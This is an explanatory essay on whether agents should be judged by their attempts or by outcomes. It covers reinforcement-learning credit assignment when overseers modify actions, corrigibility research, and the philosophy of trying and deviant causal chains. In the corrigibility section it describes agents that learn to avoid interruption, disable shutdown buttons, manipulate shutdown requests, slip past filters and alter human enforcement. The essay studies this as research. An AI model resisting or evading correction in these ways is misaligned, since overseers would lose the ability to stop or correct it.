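# Should an agent be evaluated on what it tried or on what happened?

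## From choice to effect: where an attempt and its result come apart

An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal: a person, a robot, a computer program. Evaluating an agent means assigning its conduct something such as blame, praise or, for a machine that learns, a number called reward. What an agent tried to do and what happened usually match, so it rarely matters which one the evaluator looks at. They differ when something intervenes between the choice and its effect. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long argued over such cases. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied them since the mid-2010s, because their agents often work under a person who can stop or change their actions.

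Suppose a program built on a language model sends out a company's invoices. It writes a correct invoice for one customer but issues a command to email it to another. Before the command runs, a reviewer notices the mistake and corrects the address. The right customer receives the invoice and pays.

Such arrangements are common. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, a person can approve, edit or reject a pending command, and the standard example of an edit is changing an email's recipient. After an edit, the software attaches a note for the model, which reads "The call recorded in your message is the one you produced" and adds that a different call ran. Developers can switch the note off. Sometimes a short script makes the change instead of a person. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes one that changes the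 destination of every file Claude, the company's model, asks to write, so that the file is saved in a separate folder. The result returned to Claude names the new location, not the one it requested. In both cases, the history of a single step contains two commands, the one the model issued and the one that ran.

Three facts bear on the invoice program's score, each about a different stage of the same event. The program was working towards the right end and had a correct invoice. But the command it issued would have shown one customer's bill to another. Even so, the customer has the invoice, which was the purpose of the job.

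### Four stages and the gaps between them

The stages need fixed names.

1. The **intention** is what the agent aims to bring about: this customer has this invoice.
2. The **proposed action** is the action the agent selects and sends out, before anyone or anything alters it: the command with the wrong address.
3. The **executed action** is the action that actually takes place: the command with the right address.
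4. The **outcome** is what happens in the world as a result of the executed action: the customer gets the invoice and pays.

When an agent proposes an action that does not serve its intention, the cause is usually error, as it was with the invoice program.

There are more ways for an executed action to differ from the one the agent proposed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, list supervisors who step in, built-in constraints, defective motors, random moves that engineers add to make an agent explore, and errors introduced when engineers compress an agent's decision rule to fit small hardware. An agent can also damage itself. In one of their test tasks, a simulated agent crosses a grid and may pick up a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

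After an agent acts, chance can still affect the outcome. A mail server might fail, or the customer might have closed the account. Good luck can also make up for a mistake, since the wrong customer might have forwarded the invoice to the right one.

A **correction** is any step by an authorised overseer that blocks, replaces or halts an action, or changes the agent's goal. Whisky and broken motors are not corrections, although their effect on the executed action may look the same from outside.

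### Good and bad attempts, good and bad results

Psychologists who study moral judgment vary the attempt and the result separately. In *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, participants read 24 short stories that do this. In one, Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison, and the friend either dies or survives. *Which Matters More* uses a similar story in which Sun Yao sprays insecticide, believing that a neighbour is either out or at home, and the neighbour either notices nothing or suffers acute poisoning. The table compares Grace's four cases with four that could arise with the invoice program.

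| Attempt and result | Grace's coffee | The invoice program |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempt, good result | She adds sugar, believing it to be sugar. The friend is fine. | It picks the right address, and the invoice arrives. |
| Good attempt, bad result | She believes the powder is sugar, but it is poison. The friend dies. | It picks the right address. The reviewer misreads the list and substitutes a wrong one. |
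| Bad attempt, good result | She believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar. The friend is fine. | It picks a wrong address, and the reviewer repairs it. |
| Bad attempt, bad result | She knowingly adds poison. The friend dies. | It picks a wrong address, and nobody notices. |

The attempts in the third row are bad for different reasons. Grace's is bad because of her intention, since she wants her friend dead. The invoice program's is bad only at the second stage, because it aims at the right thing but selects the wrong command. So "judge the attempt" is ambiguous. It may mean judging the intention or the proposed action, and in the invoice case the two verdicts differ.

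The second row matters too. Overseers make mistakes, and a reviewer can turn a sound proposal into a bad outcome.

### How a learning agent uses a score

An evaluation of a person may end with the verdict, but in **reinforcement learning**, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, the score is also used to change the agent's later behaviour.

The **state** is the situation in which the agent acts, which for the invoice program includes the draft, the customer list and anything else relevant to the next step. The **policy** is the rule by which the agent selects actions in each state. It may be a set of probabilities, where π(a|s) is the chance of selecting action *a* in state *s*. The **reward** is the number that training is meant to increase. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines these pieces in a Markov decision process, the standard model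 of the subject. This model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a rule that assigns rewards, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent aims at the **discounted return**, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step and the rest follow in order. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. With γ = 0 only the present step counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

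The value **Q(s,a)** is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. An action with no immediate reward can therefore have a high Q because it leads to a better state.

The agent does not know these values at the start. In the simplest methods it keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, tries things, and after each step shifts one entry towards what it has just observed:

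new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − old Q(s,a)]

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, a small fraction. If the entry for some final step is 0.4, the step earns a reward of 1, and α is 0.1, the entry rises to 0.46. As it rises, the policy comes to favour that action in that state. Large language models have no such table. Training adjusts their internal weights instead, but it still makes whatever the training method credits with a high reward more likely.

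In the standard model, the letter *a* stands for both the action the agent selects and the action that takes place. This is harmless as long as nothing comes between them. Langlois and Everitt therefore extended the model to a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent has policy π. If nothing interferes, this probability equals π(a|s) and the extended model is equivalent to the standard one. When a reviewer rewrites commands, the probability differs from π(a|s). Neither model has a symbol for the agent's intention, so a designer who wants to reward good intentions has to infer them from something else.

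### Two questions that are easy to run together

"Should we score the attempt or the result?" sounds like one question. For a learning agent there are two.

An evaluator has to choose which event to score. In the invoice case, the reviewer could rate the proposed command, which was bad, or the delivery, which was good.

The other is **which action receives the credit**. To **credit** an action is to assign a reward to it, making it more or less likely. The reward has to change an entry in the table of estimates, either the one for the command that the program proposed or the one for the command that ran.

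Deciding what the score measures does not settle which command gets the credit. Suppose the program proposes the wrong address, but the executed command has the right one, and the score is high because it measures the delivery. If the proposed command gets the credit, training makes the wrong address more likely, because a good result followed it. If the executed command gets the credit, training makes the right address more likely, although the program never selected it, and leaves the estimate for the wrong address unchanged.

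Now suppose the score measures the proposal and is therefore low. Crediting it to the proposed command makes the wrong address less likely. Crediting it to the executed command would be a mistake, because the low score would then count against the right address.

Saying that an agent "should be judged by results" therefore doesn't specify which behaviour the judgment will strengthen. Depending on which command is credited, the program can learn to repeat its mistake or learn the reviewer's answer. Later sections cover how much these rules differ numerically and which of the two commands common learning methods credit.

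### Correction, and why an agent may come to resist it

Overseers also need to correct agents for reasons other than a wrong address. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal: the designers specified it wrongly, the agent learned something other than what they specified, or their wishes have changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes changes to an agent's goals from interventions in its everyday activities. The reviewer's edit is an everyday intervention. In both cases, the overseer must have the authority to act. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, limit interruption to methods the designers have specified, which excludes interference by unauthorized people.

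Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for the trait that designers want here. They call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as ...". Their requirements are demanding, and include not deceiving the programmers and repairing a broken shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates as getting an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. In what follows, **corrigible** means having no incentive to prevent, evade or manipulate correction, a standard that an agent can meet without helping anybody.

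Hudson turns the idea into a test, which supposes that the agent's goal would survive every update its overseers request. If the agent's best actions would then differ, some of its actual behavior is a response to the prospect of an update, and the goal is not corrigible.

By default, human interventions can give an agent the wrong incentive, as a small example from Orseau and Armstrong shows. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1, because fetching matters more. It rains half of the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns 0. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6 even before counting the time spent going out. So the robot learns to stay inside, which the designers never wanted, since fetching boxes is still the more important job.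 The robot's reward estimates include the human interventions as if they were part of the task.

Staying indoors is a mild way for the robot to avoid correction. If some available action, such as disabling the shutdown button, would let it finish its trips in the rain, that action has a high Q for the same reason. Training will favour this kind of resistance even if the robot has no resentment and no wish to survive.

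Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent may respond to oversight. It may steer towards states in which overseers have less influence over it, by hiding or by switching off the means of control. Or it may adapt its present behaviour so that the overseer allows it, for instance by choosing actions that do not trigger a filter.

Hudson uses a grid puzzle to show how the obvious remedy, a penalty for disobedience, goes wrong. An agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. With no added penalty or reward, the agent does best to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designers penalise refusal, it does best to detour and press the button. If they reward compliance instead, it does best to loop back and trigger requests on purpose. Penalising both refusal and pressing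 the button would work in this puzzle, but only because the designers can list every way of preventing a request.

Correcting the goal itself raises the same difficulty more sharply, since an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the incentive extends to the people in charge, because an agent has a reason to alter human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. Hudson cites one exception, a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent that tries to serve a person's interests, but is unsure what they are, accepts shutdown because the request is evidence about those interests.

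Also, not every correction reduces the agent's reward. If the invoice program is scored on deliveries, the reviewer's edits raise its score, so it has no incentive to resist them, but it also has little incentive to get the address right. Langlois and Everitt mention a self-driving car whose supervisor takes over in training whenever it is about to leave the road. The car should not learn to rely on this, because the supervisor may be gone after training.

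## What trying is, and whether it is the one thing an agent cannot fail to do

Much of the appeal of judging agents by their attempts is that trying seems to be the one part of acting that nothing outside the agent can spoil. An overseer can replace an agent's command, or a mail server can lose its message, but the agent still tried. Whether trying really is immune to outside interference depends on what it consists of, which philosophers of action disagree about.

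### Acting directly

A man opens a door by pushing it, and pushes it by moving his arm. Moving his arm seems to be a **basic action**, one that the agent does not do by doing something else. Arthur Danto, whose papers of the 1960s made the term familiar, thought that the man performs two actions, and that the basic one causes the other. Donald Davidson replied that there is only one. Fink (2011) defends Davidson in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?* Moving the arm is enough to make the door swing open. If it also caused a second action that made the door swing open, it would cause the same swing twice, once directly and once through the second action.

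Davidson's example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Moving her hand and killing the king are one action under two descriptions, and the second mentions an effect of the action, the king's death. Davidson concluded that "We never do more than move our bodies". On this view the king's death is not part of what the queen did, but it determines whether we can call her action a killing. If a servant had filled the vial with water, she would have moved her hand in the same way, but her action would have been a failed attempt at murder.

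The usual argument that there must be basic actions is a regress. Knowing that you make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion is no use to someone who can't mix a Martini. Knowing that you mix a Martini by doing certain other things helps her only if she can do those things. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, concludes that people must be able to put some of their know-how into practice directly, since otherwise no chain of means would ever reach an action.

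Michael Thompson and Douglas Lavin nevertheless doubt that any action is basic. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from the gate to the front door. On the way she pushes it to the halfway point, and she does so because she is pushing it to the door. The same goes for the first half of that half, and so on. Every intentional action would then have a first part that the agent performs in order to perform the whole, so none would be basic. Lavin also objects to the very idea of a basic action. If the agent's reasoning stops at "move the arm" and her body does the rest, she is a spectator to the rest, and it is hard to see why it counts as her doing.

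Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, answers that the person pushing the stone may have no idea where the halfway point is. If told to push the stone exactly that far, she would first have to find out where that was. So she is pushing intentionally when the stone passes the halfway point, but she does not intentionally push it to that point. Small does not say whether such replies succeed, and thinks they do not address Lavin's other objection. Small's solution is that skilled actions do contain means and ends, but in a different form from the one deliberation gives them. This seems right about the regress at least. The regress shows that an agent must be able to do some things without first working out how, and those things can still have parts.

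A person can fail even to move an arm. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, imagines a physiotherapist who asks a paralysed patient to move an arm. The patient tries, and nothing happens. McGinn suggests amending Davidson's remark to say that we never do more than try.

### What "trying" refers to

Brian O'Shaughnessy, and Jennifer Hornsby in her earlier work, held that every bodily action involves trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives an argument that this trying is mental. People move their arms by trying to move them. By Davidson's principle, if someone does one thing by doing another, the two are the same act. So moving the arm is the same act as trying to move it, and the arm's going up is only an effect, like the light coming on when someone flips a switch. People also tend to know immediately what they are trying to do, which suggests that the act is mental.

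We don't have to accept any of this. "She tried to turn on the light" may mean only that she did something aimed at turning it on, such as flipping the switch. George Wilson and Timothy Cleveland held roughly this view, called the physical action theory, on which an attempt to do something is a physical action aimed at doing it.

Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, argues against the view that an attempt is identical with an action. He imagines a man who has to start a pump, lower a barrier and close a sluice to slow a flood, where doing fewer than all three will not slow the water at all. The man makes one attempt but performs three actions. The attempt can't be identical with each of them, because they are not identical with one another, and there is no reason to pick one. A defender could divide the attempt into stretches of time and match each to an action, but the man may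 lower the barrier with one hand while closing the sluice with the other. The defender could instead say that the attempt is the sum of the actions. But a sum has its parts necessarily, and attempts do not seem to. Two people can disagree about whether Edmund Hillary forged a route through the Khumbu Icefall in 1953 and still be talking about the same attempt on Everest. Ruben admits that intuitions about this differ.

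His other argument is harder to rebut. William James described patients who tried to move but performed no action, which philosophers call naked trying. If they performed no physical action, their attempt can't have been a physical action.

A more radical response is that "try" does not name an event. J. F. M. Hunter thought that we ask what trying is only because we mistake the word for one that records an action. On Ludwig's version of this view, in *Let me go and try*, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", and the "something" differs from case to case. For the paralysed patient, it may be no more than forming the intention to move the arm now. Ruben also denies that attempts are events. He holds that to say someone tried is to say that she would have succeeded intentionally if all the conditions for success had held, though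 Payton (2021) disputes this theory.

What an evaluator assesses when judging an attempt depends on which of these theories is right. If trying is a mental act, the attempt takes place entirely within the agent's mind, before anything can interfere. If it is a physical action, the man at the flood already relies on the pump when he tries. If "try" names no event, there is no separate attempt to evaluate, only what the agent did and what she meant to achieve by it.

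### Trying when success is easy

Judging everyone by their attempts also requires that people try whenever they act on purpose, but ordinary speech suggests that they don't. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm, he does not usually try to raise it. Similarly, if someone says she tried to toast a bagel, her listeners will assume that something went wrong.

O'Shaughnessy's answer, as *Are you trying?* reconstructs it, is that a remark can be true and still odd to make. It is odd to say that the president is sober this morning, unless someone insists that he was drunk at breakfast. Any action might fail, however routine. Suppose an onlooker who believes that the toaster is broken says "she is trying to toast a bagel", but the toaster works. The onlooker still seems to have spoken truly, and her mistake about the toaster did not make the other woman do anything extra. If that woman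 was trying, so is everybody who toasts a bagel in the normal way. Danto made a similar point with the example of someone who fails to reach Jones by telephone, says that she will try again, dials the same number and gets through, having done nothing different the second time.

*Are you trying?* gives another example involving a phone call. You ring your son's teacher once, get no answer and give up. When your spouse complains that you didn't even try, you could say "true, but I wasn't motivated" or "I did, but not very hard", and it is unclear that any fact makes one reply right and the other wrong. Schroeder (2001), in *The Concept of Trying*, also finds the arguments that every action involves trying unconvincing. The disagreement is over whether the onlooker's doubt only gives her a reason to mention the trying or is part of what makes her remark appropriate. Philosophers who think trying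 requires doubt or difficulty hold the second view.

Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that trying need not take effort. You often know that if you tried to raise your arm, you would succeed without effort, and you couldn't know this if effortless success ruled out trying. They grant that "try" sometimes means "try hard", as when a tennis player boasts of winning without even trying. Their subject is the most permissive sense of the word, in which any amount of effort will do. In that sense, a woman who trained for Everest and bought tickets to Nepal has tried to climb it, even though a pandemic stopped her from leaving home. People try in this sense whenever they do almost anything on purpose, so we learn little about how well they did it from the fact that they tried.

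### Trying to try

People can fail at most of the things they try to do. Holguín and Lederman ask whether there is anything at which they can't, and use these definitions:

- Doing something is **essentially successful** if, necessarily, anyone who tries to do it does it.
- Doing something is **essentially attempted** if, necessarily, anyone who does it tries to do it.
- Doing something is **agentially perfect** if it is both.

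Thinking about Confucius may be essentially successful, since you can hardly try to think about him without having him in mind. But it is not essentially attempted, because he may come to mind without your trying, as when someone says his name. Defrauding the state may be essentially attempted, if nobody does it without trying, but it is not essentially successful, because many people try and fail. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying is agentially perfect, meaning that it is both essentially successful and essentially attempted, because trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it.

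Anyone who claims that trying to try to do something is already trying to do it must first show that people can try to do what they believe to be impossible. Suppose they can't. Then someone who is certain that nobody can square the circle can't try to square it. But if she wrongly believes that people can try to do the impossible, she could still try to try without trying.

Their main example is a brick wall that you are certain you can't push over. You might push with all your strength to show shareholders in a wall-building company how solid it is. If you only pretended to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. And if the wall did fall, it would be strange to explain that you had only been acting as if you were trying. They go further and say that a teacher can try to trisect a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compass in front of a class, even while knowing that nobody can do it.

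Many people would say that they can't even try to lift a rock while staying perfectly still. Holguín and Lederman think these people just haven't thought of a way to try. Asked to lift the rock with their minds, most people will stare at it and picture it rising.

The wall-pusher doesn't want the wall to fall and, according to Holguín and Lederman, doesn't intend to push it over either. Ludwig agrees that she is trying to push it over but concludes that she also intends to, because he thinks trying requires intending. On his view, if she has a good reason to try, she has a good reason to intend, even without hope of success. He must therefore accept that people can intend to do what they are sure they won't do.

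Holguín and Lederman argue that anyone who tries to try thereby tries. Suppose someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, and you answer "no, but I tried to try". If you fell short of trying on purpose, you must have had some idea of what trying to try without trying would be like, and it is hard to say what that could be. If you didn't do it on purpose, something went wrong, but it is no easier to say what, since a different facial expression, for example, would hardly have made you succeed in trying.

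In the other direction, they argue that anyone who tries also tries to try. If a friend advises you to try to try something impossible, such as moving a wall, you can follow the advice by pushing at the wall, without doing anything beforehand.

The best counterexample they consider involves a yoga teacher who tells students to breathe from the diaphragm naturally, without trying. One student does it in a conscious, laboured way. He tried to breathe from the diaphragm, but he surely did not try to try, since he wanted to avoid trying. They reply that a person can try to do something and try not to do it at once, like a darts player who has learned that the best way to hit the bullseye is to aim a foot above it. They also suspect that the example depends on reading "try" as "consciously try". The student consciously tried without consciously trying to try, but much trying is not conscious.

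Ludwig holds that one cannot try to try at all. Holguín and Lederman concede that their positive arguments alone would not have persuaded them, and they accept the thesis because the objections to it also look weak. So the thesis is plausible, but much of its support comes from the difficulty of imagining an exception.

Holguín and Lederman hold that, foreseen side effects aside, whatever people do intentionally they do by trying to do it. Nobody does a basic action by doing something else, so a basic action must be identical with trying to do it. This threatens to start a new regress of means, in which we try by trying to try, and so on forever. But if trying to try is just trying, the regress never adds a further action.

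### What an agent chooses between

According to decision theory, a person should choose the best of her options. One view is that these options are outward acts, such as winning a game, and another is that they are attempts.

The two can lead to different choices, as another example from Holguín and Lederman shows. You are playing chess against a much stronger friend, who will be devastated if you win and just as devastated if you don't really try. You have a 1% chance of winning if you do your best. Suppose that devastating your friend has a utility of −100, and that your friend can always tell when you aren't really trying. Trying your hardest has an expected utility of 0.01 × −100 = −1, while pretending to try has a utility of −100, so you should try your hardest to win. If your options were simply winning and losing, losing would have the higher expected utility, because losing does not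 in itself upset your friend. But the only way to make sure of losing is to play badly on purpose, which has a utility of −100.

John Pollock held that an option must be something the agent cannot try to do and fail. This rules out winning at chess and raising an arm. Pollock thought it ruled out trying as well, because he believed that people can't try to do what they consider impossible. Holguín and Lederman's wall example is meant to remove this obstacle. They add that Pollock's requirement would be of little use if an agent could try to try and fail. For example, a guarantee that you would think about Confucius if you tried would be much less useful if you could fail in trying to try.

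Brian Hedden proposes that a person's options are the decisions she is able to make at the time, because what she ought to do in light of her beliefs should depend on her mind, not on facts about her muscles that she can't know. Koon objects that her ability to decide can itself depend on such facts. If a chip in someone's brain would kill her as soon as it detected the neural events leading to a certain decision, she can't make that decision, although her mind may be exactly like that of a person who can. Koon concludes that options depend partly on things outside the mind. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a description of an option should include nothing the agent is unsure of but still distinguish it from every other option, and that familiar descriptions often can't do both. He suggests adding special propositions to the theory solely to represent options.

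There is a good case for evaluating agents on their attempts if what matters is that an agent cannot try to make an attempt and fail. But the chip is as much a problem for attempts as for decisions, because it could just as easily be set to detect an attempt.

### Whether evaluation should stop at the attempt

Agential perfection says that there is one thing nobody can try to do and fail. Holguín and Lederman distinguish it from both ability and control, so it does not by itself support the argument that evaluation should stop at trying because only trying is wholly within the agent's power.

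Someone with the chip in her head may be unable to try. So may someone who has no way of thinking about the task, such as proving that a particular number is prime when it has more digits than the universe has atoms. A person can also try without being in control of trying. Brainwashed people try to do things they would otherwise never have attempted. They also try to try to do them, so their attempts are agentially perfect too. If we excuse them, it is because of what led to the attempt, so our judgment depends on something that came before the trying.

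Agential perfection is only the thesis that there is no gap between trying to try and trying. If the two are the same thing, the thesis is unsurprising, and it leaves open whether a person could have tried something else. It does rule out one kind of luck. A person can succeed by fluke, as when someone defuses a bomb by guessing the code (a problem for the next section), but nobody who tries to try ends up trying by fluke. Other kinds of luck remain, including luck in what a person is tempted to attempt. The nature of trying does not settle how far blame should be free of luck, which is a question for moral philosophy.

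The argument also depends on which theory of trying is correct. It works well enough if trying is a mental act, as O'Shaughnessy holds. But if the physical action theory is correct, someone may try to stop a flood by starting a pump, and he doesn't fully control whether the pump starts. A defender could narrow the attempt to pressing the button, then to moving a finger, and finally to an attempt like the paralysed patient's, which moved nothing. An attempt that small may be safe from interference, but it leaves out most of what people want to evaluate, such as whether the man chose a sensible way to stop the flood.

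### Two things that "what it tried" can mean

A doctor wants to relieve a patient's pain. She confuses two drugs and orders fifty milligrams of one whose safe dose is five. The pharmacist notices and dispenses five, and the pain goes away. Like the invoice program, the doctor has a good intention but proposes the wrong action.

Suppose a doctor orders fifty milligrams of a drug to relieve a patient's pain, when the correct dose is five. She tried to relieve the patient's pain, and she also tried to give the patient fifty milligrams. Both descriptions are true, but they call for different verdicts. The hospital has no reason to doubt that she cares about her patients, but it has good reason to check her prescriptions, because her order could have killed someone. Now suppose a second doctor wants the patient dead, wrongly believes that five milligrams is fatal, and orders five. His intention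 is murderous, but his order is correct, so a pharmacist who looks only at the order will approve it.

Ludwig's analysis shows where the ambiguity comes from. If trying is doing something with an intention, every report of an attempt has two parts, the thing done and the aim. It also matters how the agent thinks of what she is doing. In Ludwig's example, a man tries to intimidate someone who is talking back to him and who is, in fact, a Harvard professor. It does not follow that the man was trying to intimidate a Harvard professor. In the same way, the first doctor did not try to order a dangerous dose, though the dose she tried to order was dangerous. We therefore need to know how she saw the order to judge her intention, and what the drug does to judge the order itself.

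If Holguín and Lederman are right, we may not be able to tell what someone tried to do even from both parts together. Suppose there are people behind the brick wall who would die if it fell. The woman who pushes at it is certain that it will hold, and intends only to show how strong it is. Her proposed action is to push as hard as she can, which is reckless if her certainty is misplaced. She is trying to push the wall over, though she neither intends nor wants to.

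## When the intended result comes about in the wrong way

If someone defuses a bomb by guessing the code, the attempt and the result are both good, but the attempt succeeds only by luck. Philosophers of action have found a more puzzling kind of case, in which an agent's intention causes the intended result but the agent still does not bring it about intentionally.

Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the man falls. The climber's desire to drop the man causes the fall, but he does not drop him intentionally.

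In a **deviant causal chain**, an intention causes the intended result, but the agent does not bring it about intentionally. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, says we can invent such cases by imagining that an intention causes an involuntary reaction that happens to be just what the agent intended. In one of Alfred Mele's examples, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass of water to distract his commentator, and the idea upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over.

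### What the climber refutes

Davidson proposed that a person acts with a certain intention if attitudes and beliefs that make sense of the action cause it "in the right way". Without those last words, the analysis requires only that the person's attitudes make sense of the behaviour and cause it. The climber meets both conditions, so they are not sufficient for intentional action.

They may still be necessary. Davidson brought in causation because someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. He thought the real reason was the one that caused the action, and the climber example doesn't count against that. Replacing the climber's desire with an intention doesn't help. As Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the climber could decide to let go at once and then lose his grip from nerves before he acts on the decision.

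John Bishop calls the climber's case basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the bodily movement. In nonbasic deviance, it goes wrong between the movement and a later result. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Because the gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, his case is a counterexample only to an analysis of what it is to do a particular thing intentionally, such as killing someone. The climber did nothing intentionally, so that case is also a counterexample to an analysis of what it is to act intentionally at all.

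The two kinds differ in whether the chain goes wrong before or after the agent acts, not in whether it goes wrong inside or outside the body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and he feels better. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted.

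An overseer who replaces a command intervenes somewhere else again, after the agent has proposed an action and before any action takes place.

### Attempts to say what the right way is

Myles Brand tried to solve the climber case by requiring that there be no gap between the intention and the start of the bodily process, which leaves no time for nervousness to interfere. Dorothy Mitchell similarly held that an intention must accompany the act. Bishop replied that even an intention formed at the last instant could make a hand jerk. He also doubted that it makes sense to speak of a cause right next to its effect, any more than of two points right next to each other on a line. Keil objects that the condition excludes too much, since people often act intentionally some time after the mental event that led them to act. Requiring immediate causation also doesn't solve the gunman case, because the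 gunman's intention moved his finger in the normal way.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop looked instead at whether the movement is sensitive to the intention's content. If the climber had intended to let out one metre of rope, hands working normally would have let out a metre, but shaking hands would still have dropped the man.

Sensitivity needs careful definition, however. Markus Schlosser suggested that the climber's intention did not cause the slip in virtue of its content, because nervousness has no content. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, answers that the content did matter, since an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved anyone. The case seems to lack a detailed match between what the climber intends and what his hands do, and Peacocke's definition does not guarantee such a match. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*,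 imagines an agent whose body always does the exact opposite of what he intends. His movements depend lawfully on his intentions, but they are hardly intentional.

A third approach defines action by control instead of causes. Harry Frankfurt held that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it happens. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the wheel. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci adopts this view and argues that loss of control explains both standard cases, since the climber could not control his hands and the gunman could not control the pigs.

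Mele replied that the driver can be satisfied with the car's course only if he has some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention could then be a cause of his coasting. Di Nucci grants that the driver could have such an intention but denies that he needs one. On his view, the driver may intend only to get home, and let the car roll because coasting doesn't prevent that.

Mele and Moser tried to add guidance to the causal theory by requiring the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, so he does not kill intentionally when the pigs trample his victim. Di Nucci objects that an accident can satisfy any plan. Suppose the gunman plans to kill by hitting his victim in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact throws the victim onto a knife, which kills him. If we require the plan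 to rule out the knife, a different accident could still satisfy it, and ruling out every such accident would take more detail than anyone could have in mind.

The climber and the gunman do seem to lack control. But causal theorists want to explain what it is for an agent to control a movement, so they can't take the notion of control for granted. Guidance in Frankfurt's sense is also hard to extend to results, because a good marksman can kill intentionally even though he can't adjust the bullet in flight.

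### Doing without a criterion

Davidson thought that nobody could spell out the right way for an intended result to come about. Conditions that excluded every deviant causal chain would amount to a strict law that an intentional action of a certain kind occurs whenever they hold. He believed that no such laws connect mental states with bodily movements.

Keil agrees, and gives another reason why the task is hard. Intentions leave most details open, as Flaubert's novel may leave open whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman never noticed the pigs, so his plan didn't rule them out. He can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that. Keil therefore proposes that a deviant chain departs from what would have matched the agent's intention, as the agent specifies that intention in retrospect.

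To prevent the agent from making things up, Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication in advance. Suppose a footballer shoots, the goalkeeper touches the ball, and it still goes in on a slightly different path. The footballer would have taken the same shot, so he scored intentionally. The gunman would presumably have aimed better, so he fails the test. Keil thinks that the agent's state of mind at the time already settles how he would have answered. But a causal theorist can't use this solution, because what the agent says after the event did not cause the event.

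Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, argues that we do not need a general criterion. He notes that when someone kicks a ball, many of the leg's movements just happen. The desire to kick causes them, but they do not respond to its content. The kick is still intentional, so a rule strict enough to exclude the climber's nerves may exclude ordinary actions too.

An evaluator doesn't need a criterion for cases that everyone agrees on, such as the climber's. People agree much less about causal chains that involve another person.

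### Chains that run through someone else's choice

Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and then stimulates her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intended. If she had intended something else, her body would have done that instead, so her movements are fully sensitive to her intentions. Peacocke still denies that they are her intentional actions, because she did not originate them. He adds the condition that the causal chain from an intention to a movement must not run through another person's intentions.

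In Bishop's counterexample, a patient can move only with the help of a device outside her skull. One day the device breaks, and an assistant holds the broken wires together until someone can solder them. The patient could not move if the assistant refused to help, but she still seems to be moving her own body. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* uses this case against Peacocke. The causal theory allows chains that pass through nerves and wires, so a ban on chains that pass through another person's action needs a justification.

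Peacocke also has a case against the idea that the trouble arises because the patient can't rely on the neurophysiologist, who might do something else next time. Suppose that a chemical that happens to be in someone's brain keeps the signals to her muscles from becoming scrambled. She acts intentionally today even though she has no guarantee that the chemical will be there tomorrow.

Bishop's own explanation is that the neurophysiologist decides how the patient's body will move, even if he makes it his policy to match her intentions. To turn this into a definition, Bishop looked at how people steer their movements as they make them, by sensing where their limbs are and adjusting. In his definition, someone performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

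1. she has a basic intention to do it;
2. this intention causes behaviour of the right type, through a mechanism that is sensitive to the intention's content; and
3. if the mechanism involves feedback, the feedback returns to her own central mental processes, if it goes to anyone's.

Bishop thinks the neurophysiologist case fails the third condition, because the neurophysiologist monitors the patient's limbs and makes the adjustments himself. The case of the assistant with the wires meets the condition, because the patient still feels her arm move and corrects the movement.

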